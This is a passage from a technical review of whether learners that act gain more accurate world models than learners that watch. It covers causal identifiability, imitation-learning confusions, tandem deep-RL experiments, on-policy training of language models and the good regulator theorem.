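Newer theorems allow less precise interventions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that the whole causal graph can be recovered even if each intervention changes several unknown variables at once and those variables still partly depend on their usual causes. However, this requires many sufficiently different datasets, and a recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its direct causes.

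Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show in *Beyond identifiability* that fewer interventions are needed if each one can change several variables. The number required then grows only with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables, so going from a thousand hidden variables to a million only doubles it. No method can improve on that rate, even one that observes every variable directly. They also bound the error for limited data, which most earlier theorems do not. However, their result covers only observations that are linear mixtures of the hidden variables, which camera images are not.

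The method in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2026) works without anyone cutting a causal link, as long as the same quantities tend to take different values in different experimental conditions and there are two more conditions than quantities. The paper's network recovered the stiffness and damping of a spring from simulated recordings, without labels. Its outputs had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true values under the varied conditions, and 0.71 on data without that variation.

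Assumptions can also replace interventions altogether. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that a learner can recover the hidden state from passive data, up to a linear transformation, if that state has a Gaussian distribution. *DSReg* (2026) goes further and recovers the individual variables, except for their order and signs. However, a learner that cannot intervene often has no way to check the assumption.

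This works much better in theory than in the laboratory. For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. They set the colours and angles themselves, so they could check whether a method recovered the true settings. None of the three methods they tested did so consistently. The method from Buchholz and colleagues reached an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated images of the tunnel but only 0.29 on real ones, probably because real images contain noise that the method does not account for. Duffy and colleagues tested their network only on simulated systems.

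### Acting the same way every time

None of these theorems requires the learner to make the interventions itself, and an agent that does act may still learn nothing about the effects of its actions. Let $z$ be how far a room is from its target temperature and $a$ the output of a heating and cooling unit. Suppose that $z_{t+1} = z_t + a_t$ and that the agent always chooses $a_t = -0.5\,z_t$. The gap then halves at every step. However many times the agent acts, a model in which the gap halves by itself and the unit does nothing predicts its data as well as the true model does.

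*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can recover the effects of actions if the actions still vary when the state stays the same. The proof covers linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the learner observes the system through an unknown nonlinear function. It also requires a second condition for the learner to recover the state. If the actions vary only slightly, a model can have a low training error and still be badly wrong about actions that the agent rarely takes. The possible error is inversely proportional to the weakest variation.

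A competent agent can make this worse, because it has little reason to vary its actions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* reports that a learner could recover the hidden state of Reacher, a simulated robot arm, when the data covered the arm's possible states evenly. It could not do so from data collected by a policy that moved the arm towards goals, because that policy kept the arm within a small part of its range.

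### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

Even when actions do vary, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from them. This can happen when a sequence model, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence, trains on records of an expert and then has to act in the expert's place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The model sees which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

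1. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The model learns both facts correctly.
2. Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random in the expert's proportions. Say it picks box 1.
3. It updates on this choice as if the expert had made it. Writing $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the chosen box,

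$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

4. It is now certain of finding the prize, before opening anything. The correct probability is 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge caused it. The model's choice has no such cause. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which removes the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ from Bayes' rule:

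$$P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = P(\theta = 1) = 0.5.$$

The agent then learns only from what it finds in the box.

In this example, opening the box would correct the delusion at once, but noisier feedback may not. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose that the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own play as evidence, the odds of machine 3 being the best, compared with any other machine, change by a factor of

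$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2.$$

So a loss raises the model's probability for machine 3 from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the play as an intervention, the first fraction drops out, the odds fall to a third of what they were, and the probability drops to about 8%. This is a serious problem for the idea that failure removes false beliefs, because here the agent acts on a false belief, fails, and then holds that belief more strongly. Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of 20 plays for each method. The deluded model settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs, while the corrected model settled on the best machine in all three.

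The hospital robot could make the same mistake if it learned from records of porters who knew each morning whether the corridor door was open. In those records, every porter who turned towards the corridor got through. The robot could then turn that way without knowing whether the door was open, and take its own turn as proof that it was. A language model's environment includes its own earlier sentences, so it can also take something it has just made up as information from someone who knew.

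The delusion arises only if the expert was influenced by a fact hidden from the model, and it matters little if the observations soon reveal that fact. Standard reinforcement learning avoids it because the agent's model of the environment does not treat actions as evidence about what caused them. To prevent it in imitators, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what the right action would have been. They argue that recordings alone cannot generally replace this expert, even if they contain every possible sequence of events.

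### Copying the wrong cause

An imitator can also mistake an effect of an action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. The images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Since the light is on in most images where the driver is braking, the network can predict braking very well from the light and ignore pedestrians. When the network drives by itself, nobody has braked first, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop.

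One sign of this failure is that the imitator performs worse when given extra information. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment that compared two networks in a realistic driving game, only one of which received the car's recent path. That network predicted held-out human driving better. But when the two networks drove, it covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other, and had about twice as many collisions. Testing on more human driving would not have exposed the problem, because the misleading pattern holds there too.

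Their remedy uses a small amount of acting. They train one network that can base its actions on any subset of the input variables, let it act on different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. Later researchers looked for less demanding remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case in which imitators repeat the previous action, and its method needs only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead varies the state in which the system starts.

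Causal confusion is still a problem. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWAM*, study recent robot models that predict a whole scene and choose actions from the same internal variables. They point out that a model can fit demonstrations of block-stacking perfectly while its actions depend partly on the tablecloth. Their solution, which needs no interventions, limits how many variables can influence the actions. They prove that under certain conditions this separates the real causes from the rest. The method raised overall success rates in simulation and on a real robot. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) is more pessimistic about the field, arguing that each known form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, that none of these fixes has been shown to work on another form, and that the general remedy of asking an expert during training is expensive.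 Some researchers attribute the failures to the unfamiliar situations that an imitator's own actions lead it into, rather than to confusion about causes.

### Learning to experiment from other agents' experiments

A passive learner can learn about causes, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a network to imitate an expert, and the network never acted during training. The expert worked in a world with five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every episode. It first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best intervention.

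In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The network then acted in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best possible ones more closely than they matched those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had given the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, the network also learned to experiment on just the relevant five, including combinations it had never seen.

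A similar test used Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In each episode, the model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering two of these features, and the model then faced episodes where the third determined the reward. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

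Lampinen and colleagues conclude that passive data need not be observational. Experimental results are still evidence about cause and effect when a learner reads about them instead of running the experiment. The internet is full of accounts of experiments, repairs and debugging sessions, often with explanations, so a model trained on internet text has seen many interventions.

This seems to contradict Ortega and colleagues, who say that recordings are generally not enough, but the experts in the two cases had different information. The expert with the boxes had information that was hidden from the imitator, so its choices were evidence about that hidden fact. The expert in the five-variable world began every episode with no more information than the imitator and based its later choices on recorded results, so the record included every reason for its actions.

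Passive training taught the network how to find causes, but not which causes a new graph contained. The network still had to intervene on that graph to find them, because observing its variables was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues also used only small graphs without loops, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

### Does it matter who intervenes?

For learning about cause and effect, having suitable interventions in the data matters more than whether the learner made them. If the technician at the weather station records every push, anyone who reads the log can work out that a storm follows half the time when the needle is forced low. The theorems on hidden variables also depend on how the datasets differ, not on who caused the differences. Conversely, the agent with the heating and cooling unit acted constantly but learned nothing about what the unit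 does.

However, other people's interventions are useful only if the learner knows which records come from them. If the technician doesn't mark her pushes and they account for half of the low readings, storms will follow 70% of the low readings in the log, a rate that is wrong for both natural and forced lows. The technician's reasons matter too. If she pushes the needle only when she knows the pressure is low, storms will follow 90% of her pushes and the needle will appear to cause them.

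An agent is better placed to learn from its own actions than from watching someone else's. It can record which changes it made, and it has access to everything its choice depended on, so no hidden information behind the choice can distort the result, provided that it does not treat the choice itself as evidence. It can also try actions that nobody has recorded. These advantages make suitable data easier to get, but they do not give the agent a kind of knowledge that a watcher could never have.

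## Do learners that act become more accurate than learners that only watch?

A learner that acts usually gathers different data from a learner that watches, so an ordinary comparison can't separate the effect of acting from the effect of better data. A fair test gives both learners the same observations but lets only one control them. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein ran such a test in 1963 on ten pairs of kittens.

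### Kittens in a carousel

Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked while a mechanism carried the other through the same movements, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then tested whether each kitten put out its paws as a surface approached, blinked at an oncoming object, and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a drop covered with glass. Only the kittens that had walked did so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to develop visual skills.

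The carried kittens may have seen accurately and still failed the tests. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, report the objection that both kittens in a pair may have had the same visual experience, and that the carried one had not yet learned which movements to make in response. If so, the carried kitten had an accurate representation of the drop but could not use it.

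Other researchers also had trouble repeating the result. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a later study that tested whether carried kittens simply paid less attention. Some of its kittens watched toy cars racing round a track, and others could start their own cart by lifting their heads. Neither group could walk around during these sessions, but both coped with the visual cliff. Kittens that had spent as long in the light with nothing to interest them did not. This suggests that attention mattered rather than walking. But the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and Froese and Ortiz-Garin think this may have been enough active practice to explain their success.

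An experiment by Held's own group is harder to explain by attention. Each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while the apparatus carried it. It later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other. A kitten that was generally inattentive or afraid to move would have failed with both. Attention could explain this result only if kittens look less carefully while being carried.

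Experiments on people were equally inconclusive. Held's volunteers wore prisms that shifted their view sideways. They learned to compensate if they moved their own hands, but not if an experimenter moved their hands for them. Other researchers found no such difference, and a few found adaptation without any movement. According to Bermejo and colleagues, most of the field came to think that moving oneself helps but isn't essential. The psychologist Irving Rock held that it helps only because of the information it provides.

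Newer experiments try to match the two learners more closely. In one, two mice ran on balls in front of screens, and one mouse's steps controlled both screens. The other mouse's visual cortex did not develop normally. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that mice raised this way showed the usual brain response to a mismatch between movement and sight only after their movements began to affect what they saw. But Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the second mouse not only lacked control but also had worse data, because its own steps had no regular connection with what it saw.

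Froese and Ortiz-Garin avoided this problem with 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each person held a device that vibrates according to the distance of nearby objects. Both devices sat on the same sliding bar, which one person pushed while the other's hand moved passively with it. Both then judged which of two objects was wider. The experiment gave no evidence that the people in control perceived width better. But it tested adults on a short task without feedback, so it is weak evidence about learning. Several participants also reported using tricks that did not involve sensing width.

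### One player, two networks

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of the carousel for game-playing networks. These networks estimate the "action value" of each available action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it. They usually take the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally choose one at random.

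In each pair, only the "active" network played during training. Both networks learned from recordings of its play, using the same batches in the same order. They had the same design but different random starting weights. Training lasted 200 rounds of a million game steps each. After every round, the researchers let each network play separately to measure its skill, without adding this play to the training data.

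Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn from data that the active network learned from successfully. The exceptions were easy games like Pong, where the passive network succeeded partly because there are only three actions and the choice between them often makes no difference. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions as best in more than 75% of situations on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active network usually took, but much less similar for the rest. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated the values of some actions, and these overestimates grew as training continued.

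The different starting weights don't explain this. In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained one network until it played well, then made an exact copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on recordings of that play. The copy started with the same policy that produced the recordings, yet its play quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. When the researchers replaced the usual learning rule with prediction of the total reward that followed each recorded action, the copy's predictions for the recorded play became accurate, but its own play still collapsed.

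Much of the gap disappeared when 10 to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, and the whole gap disappeared at 50%.

All these errors are in action values, which estimate future reward rather than describe the world. Two networks could produce different estimates while tracking the ball and the bricks equally well. The tandem experiments did not test whether the passive network represented the state of the game less accurately.

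### Why control corrects some errors

Suppose the hospital robot estimates the value of the lift route at 4, which is correct, and that of the corridor at 9. The corridor is really worth 1, because the door is locked. If the robot chooses its own route, it will take the corridor. If it then moves its estimate halfway towards each result, the estimate falls to 5 after one trip and 3 after two, and from then on the robot takes the lift.

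A second robot starts with the same two estimates but learns only from the records of another robot that always takes the lift. Those records contain nothing about the corridor, so the second robot's estimate for it stays at 9. The first time it chooses its own route, it will drive to the locked door.

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call the first robot's advantage "corrective feedback". A learner in control tends to try the actions it overestimates, so it collects the data needed to correct those estimates. The correction can stop before the estimates are accurate. The first robot still values the corridor at 3 instead of 1 because the remaining error no longer affects its choice. This process also doesn't correct underestimates, because the robot avoids actions that look worse than they are.

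Watching can also create new errors in a neural network. The network uses the same weights to compute the value of every action, so adjusting them to fit trips by lift can also change the value of the corridor. If no trip through the corridor corrects that change, the values of a copy can become inaccurate even if they were accurate at the start.

Ostrovski and colleagues think the passive network fails mainly because it extrapolates wrongly to rarely tried actions, and that severe overestimation only makes this worse. When they gave the passive network the same learning targets as the active one, the severe overestimates disappeared but most of the gap in skill remained. That fits the robot example, because even a slight overestimate can make a bad action look like the best one.

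### When acting doesn't bring the correction

The robot got the result of its choice as soon as it reached the locked door. In most tasks the reward comes later, and many learning methods fill the gap with the learner's own estimates. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching situation $s'$, such a learner moves its value $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

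where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the estimate for $s'$ is wrong, the target is wrong as well, and repeating the action doesn't help.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven situations, with one at the start, two in the middle and four at the ends. Only the ends give a reward. Every trip passes through the start but reaches just one end. The network therefore trains most often on the start, where its target depends on other estimates, and least often on each end, where its target is the actual reward. Because the network treats similar-looking situations alike, a wrong update for one situation can also spoil a correct value for another.

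They checked this in small simulated environments where they could calculate the true values. For long periods of training, errors tended to grow in the situations the agent visited most. In a simpler task where each action led straight to its reward, visiting a situation reduced the error until learning was complete. Poor exploration can't explain the difference, because they gave the learner every possible transition and changed only how often it trained on each one.

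They also prove that this can make learning extremely slow. In some environments with $2^H$ situations, a learner that trains on its own experience needs a number of update rounds at least proportional to $\gamma^{-H}$ to reach the right values, if it ever does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, raising $H$ by ten multiplies this minimum by about 2.9. Kumar and colleagues' remedy, also called DisCor, gives more weight to experiences whose targets are probably correct. On several robot tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than a standard method's.

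The delivery argument in the first section assumes that the result of an action comes from the environment. But a learner of this kind compares most of its estimates with its other estimates, so it can act, observe what happens and still become less accurate.

### Practising on one's own mistakes

An imitator has a similar problem when it learns from recordings of an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how bad the problem can get. Suppose an imitator learns to steer a car and makes a mistake in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations in the recordings. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of the road. The recordings don't show what to do there, so every later action may be wrong too.

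In a drive of $T$ steps, a mistake at step $t$ can make every step from $t$ onwards bad. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, adding up the expected bad steps from a mistake at each $t$ gives about five per drive, even though the imitator gets 99.9% of the recorded situations right. The general bound on the extra cost is $T^2\epsilon$, or 10 here. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples this bound.

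The solution that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train an imitator on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new imitator on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

The extra cost is then at most about $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Here $\epsilon$ is the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If $u = 2$, the bound in the example is 0.2 instead of 10. The real improvement may be smaller, because the imitator can have a higher error rate in the situations it reaches itself than in the expert's. And if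 the expert can't recover from a mistake either, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

Here, the imitator's actions determine which situations enter the training data, but the expert supplies the corrections. The imitator can therefore learn from a mistake without experiencing its consequences.

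A learner may not have to act to become more accurate. A model that forecasts many steps ahead uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so its errors build up much as an imitator's do. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a method called Data as Demonstrator, which applies DAgger's idea to such forecasts. The model trains on the situations that its own predictions lead to. This exposure to its own errors makes its forecasts of the world more accurate, even though it has no control over the environment.

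Many robots today learn only from recordings of people operating them by remote control. In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, Hoffmann and Patni (2025) compare such a robot to the carried kitten. They note that the robot has one advantage, because its recordings can include the operator's motor commands, while the kitten never received its partner's. They still expect it to learn inefficiently, since it can't try an action and see what follows.

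### Language models that train on their own outputs

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of acting is training on its own text, usually called on-policy training. Training on text from people or other models is off-policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains a possible advantage of each: a model's own text contains the situations it gets into, while other text can show it behaviour that it would not yet reliably produce.

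Most comparisons change several other things at the same time. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect by training small "student" models to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They varied who wrote the text and, separately, how they measured the difference between the student's probabilities $\pi_S$ and the teacher's $\pi_T$. Their two measures, summed over all possible tokens $v$, were

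$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_T(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

The forward measure penalises a student for giving little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. The reverse measure penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, and provides almost no signal about good tokens that the student never produces.

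On medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, students that trained on their own text reached a best average accuracy of 72%, compared with 73% for those that trained on the teacher's text. Accuracy depended more on whether training used the forward or reverse measure. Forward training gave 71 to 73% with either source of text, while reverse training gave 35 to 72% and worked better with the student's own text. How much a student forgot of its earlier abilities depended mainly on the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment).

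Writing their own text did help students with harder problems. After training on an arithmetic puzzle, students that had learned from their own attempts scored 10 to 15% higher on a harder version. This advantage did not reliably last. When all the students then trained by reinforcement learning on the harder puzzle, some that had learned from the teacher's text reached the highest final scores, although they had started near zero. Piskorz and colleagues tested only students with at most 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on short answers. In a single run with longer mathematical reasoning, a student that trained on its own text did best.

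Other results from 2026 favour a model's own text more clearly. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), models that handle both images and text averaged 69.8 with their own responses and 68.6 with the teachers' responses. The study used the reverse measure, so Piskorz and colleagues' findings would predict a small advantage of this kind. *CroCo* (2026) trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The model's own answers helped in 10 of 14 settings, while answers from a different model improved its scores by at most 1.7 points and often not at all.

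A model's own text can also go out of date. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reach correct answers with less reasoning, using only those of its own answers that were correct and reasonably short. When the researchers sampled new answers continually, the model's reasoning became shorter and it stayed accurate. When they replaced the answers only seven times during training, accuracy fell substantially. Both versions learned from their own text, so the difference must come from how closely that text matched the model's current behavior.

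These experiments compared ways of controlling the training data, and a teacher or an answer key supplied the corrections. They measured how well models solve problems but did not test whether the models' representations became more accurate. A language-model agent that runs commands and learns from the results is closer to the hospital robot than these models are.

### What watchers can learn about the world

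The evidence so far concerns skill. Passive learners can also acquire accurate representations of facts. The standard example is Othello-GPT, the network that learned to track the board from game transcripts. It predicted moves but never chose one in a game.

Good predictions don't guarantee an accurate map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained neural networks on taxi routes in New York. The networks proposed legal turns almost all the time, but the street maps implied by their outputs contained streets that couldn't exist. When the researchers forced detours, performance fell sharply. Networks trained on random routes formed more accurate maps than networks trained on efficient ones, probably because random routes include turns that efficient routes leave out. All of these networks learned only by watching, so the improvement came entirely from the data.

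In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, and its predictions were accurate. But when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and different samples of solar systems led to different wrong laws. The network could predict a planet's next position without representing what makes planets move.

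Learners that only watch can do much better when the recordings include actions and their results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how text-based environments respond to an agent's actions. The models learned from tens of thousands of recorded episodes, including failed ones, and the agent in most of them was GPT-4o. In a simulated household, a trained model with seven billion parameters predicted the environment's response word for word 99.9% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only three examples. The trained model reached 98.6% in a set of science tasks and 79% in an online shop.

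Errors could still build up over many steps. To test this, the researchers let agents carry out whole tasks in the environment simulated by the model, then repeated the same actions in the real one. In the household, these replays succeeded 96% as often as agents that had worked in the real environment from the start. In the shop they succeeded only 67% as often, because the model had to generate search results itself. Giving the model real search results at the start raised the figure for one agent from 56% to nearly 100%. The model therefore needed information from the real shop but did not need to practise there.

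The results also depended on which agents were recorded. A model trained only on recordings of GPT-4o doing science tasks simulated a weaker agent badly. That agent's replays succeeded 49% as often as its real attempts. Training on the same number of episodes from four agents raised this figure to 81%, but lowered the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 87% to 75%.

### Control, data coverage or training objective?

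Ostrovski and colleagues varied their tandem experiment in ways that help to separate the possible causes.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the passive network's shortfall |
|---|---|
| The active network takes random actions more often | Much smaller |
| The game sometimes ignores the chosen action and repeats the previous one | About the same |
| The passive network learns from a larger store of past play | Slower to appear, but still large |
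| The passive network trains more on each batch | Larger |
| The passive network copies the active one's values for all actions, including those not taken | Much smaller, and gone in some games |
| The passive network keeps the active one's first four layers and trains only the last | Gone |

Most of the gap in action values seems to come from data coverage. Random actions by the player helped because they added untried actions to the recordings, but randomness in the game did not help. Copying the values of all the actions also gave the passive network information about actions the player had not taken, which removed most of the gap even though the network still controlled nothing. Other researchers had earlier trained networks successfully on recordings alone, using all 200 million steps of play instead of only the most recent million.

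Control matters because it lets a learner get the right coverage with less data. A learner most needs to see the actions it wrongly thinks are good, and these depend on its own errors. Someone else's recordings include them only by luck or by covering almost everything. This explains why a modest share of its own play helped the passive network more than a much larger store of another network's play. Ostrovski and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that this type of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data, unless something else restrains the network.

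The training objective plays a smaller part in the tandem experiments, since the copy failed even with plain prediction. For the students in Piskorz and colleagues' study, the objective made a bigger difference than who wrote the text. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, by Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), control was of little use without a suitable objective. They raised simulated agents in virtual copies of chambers where newborn chicks had seen a single object from a narrow range of angles. The agents moved freely and were rewarded only for novelty. Just 5% of them learned to recognise the object from new angles, compared with 87% of the chicks. In earlier work, similar vision networks had learned features that hold across angles in these same environments, using an objective designed for learning from images.

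There is little evidence that control makes a learner more accurate about the environment, beyond providing better data. Li, Wang and colleagues' model predicted the household almost perfectly from another agent's recordings. The tandem variation with shared layers comes closest to testing representations, because the passive network played as well as the active one once it had most of the active one's layers. Acting may have produced a better representation of the game in those layers. But Ostrovski and colleagues suggest the reason could also be that a network with only one layer left to train has less freedom to extrapolate wrongly. Probing both networks for facts such as the position of the ball would help to decide between these explanations.

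## Does competence across many goals require an accurate model of the world?

However an agent learns, it may need an accurate model of its environment to act well. If so, competence is evidence that the agent's model is accurate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed, arguing in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from a continual loop of sensing and acting, without internal representations. His critics have often cited a theorem from 1970.

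### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to events in order to keep outcomes steady. They measure its success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the same outcome always occurs. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the best regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes.
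2. It could then lower the entropy by shifting towards one of those responses, so it wasn't the best regulator after all.
3. All the best regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator could do equally well with only one of them.

The simplest of the best regulators thus always responds to the same event in the same way. This fixed link between events and responses is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a "model". They say that some regulators that aren't models are just as successful but unnecessarily complex.

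A regulator that has a fixed response to each event may respond to every event in the same way. For example, a spring that closes a fire door does the same thing whoever comes through. The door always ends up shut, so the spring is a perfect regulator and, by this definition, a model of the people who use the door. The measure of success is also odd because it counts only whether the outcome stays constant, so a thermostat that held a hospital ward at 50 °C would get a perfect score.

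John Wentworth's 2021 essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper extremely misleading. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different theorem that does cover every good regulator. It shows that an observer can always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as new input arrives. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's choice of interpretation. None of this rules out a successful agent that knows almost nothing about its environment.

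### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues get a much stronger result by considering an agent that is good at many different goals instead of one. They make these assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and these probabilities never change.
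2. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
3. The agent observes the whole state.
4. The agent doesn't choose at random, so it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Other goals combine these in a sequence or as alternatives. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so "collect the parcel, then reach Ward 6, then return to the charger" has depth 3.

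The failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance any agent could have. If $\delta = 0.04$ and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 48% of the time.

By the theorem, the agent's choices determine a close estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability.

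### How a choice reveals a probability

The first section simplified the method by having the hospital robot choose between a corridor and a lift of known reliability. The actual proof doesn't need a known reliability for comparison. Suppose a swing door sometimes sticks, so the robot gets through on 70% of its pushes. The robot has to push the door ten times, coming back after each push. It meets its goal if it flashes a light first and then gets through more than $k$ times, or if it beeps first and then gets through at most $k$ times.

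| $k$ | Chance of success after flashing | Chance of success after beeping |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 15% |
| 6 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 38% | 62% |
| 8 | 15% | 85% |

The best robot flashes when $k$ is 6 or less and beeps when $k$ is 7 or more. It switches at the median number of successes, and dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives 0.7, the correct probability that the door opens. A robot that treated the door as opening only half the time would beep at $k = 5$ and succeed 15% of the time instead of 85%.

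A less capable robot gives a less precise estimate. If $\delta = 0.5$, either signal is good enough when $k$ is 6 or 7, because the worse option still succeeds more than half as often as the better one. The robot might start beeping at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Goals with more pushes narrow this range.

The method uses only the robot's opening signal, so nobody has to watch the pushes. Repeating it for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model of the environment.

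### How accurate does the model have to be?

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. With the opening signal, ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. Write $p$ for a true transition probability and $\hat p$ for the estimate of it. Richens and colleagues prove that for any depth $n$ above 1,

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

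With a failure rate of 0.04, the formula gives these limits:

| True probability | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.006 |

Greater goal depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds on goals of depth 500 only a tenth as often as the best possible agent has the same limit of 0.10 for an even chance as the first agent in the table.

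For the 1% event at depth 50, the possible error is twice the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible without contradicting the theorem. On goals like the robot's, even a perfect agent would make the same choices whether the event happened 1% of the time or never, unless the goal included at least 69 attempts. Other goals could be more revealing. To choose correctly between producing the rare event once and tossing seven heads in a row, which has a probability of 0.8%, the agent would need to know that the rare event was more likely.

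*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that real agents are competent at some tasks and not others, so we shouldn't expect their models to be accurate everywhere. A gap can go unnoticed until a long plan depends on a rare transition, or on one that every route must pass through. The paper also points out that one such gap can ruin a worst-case guarantee like $\delta$, even if it doesn't affect most of what the agent does.

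### Agents with only immediate goals

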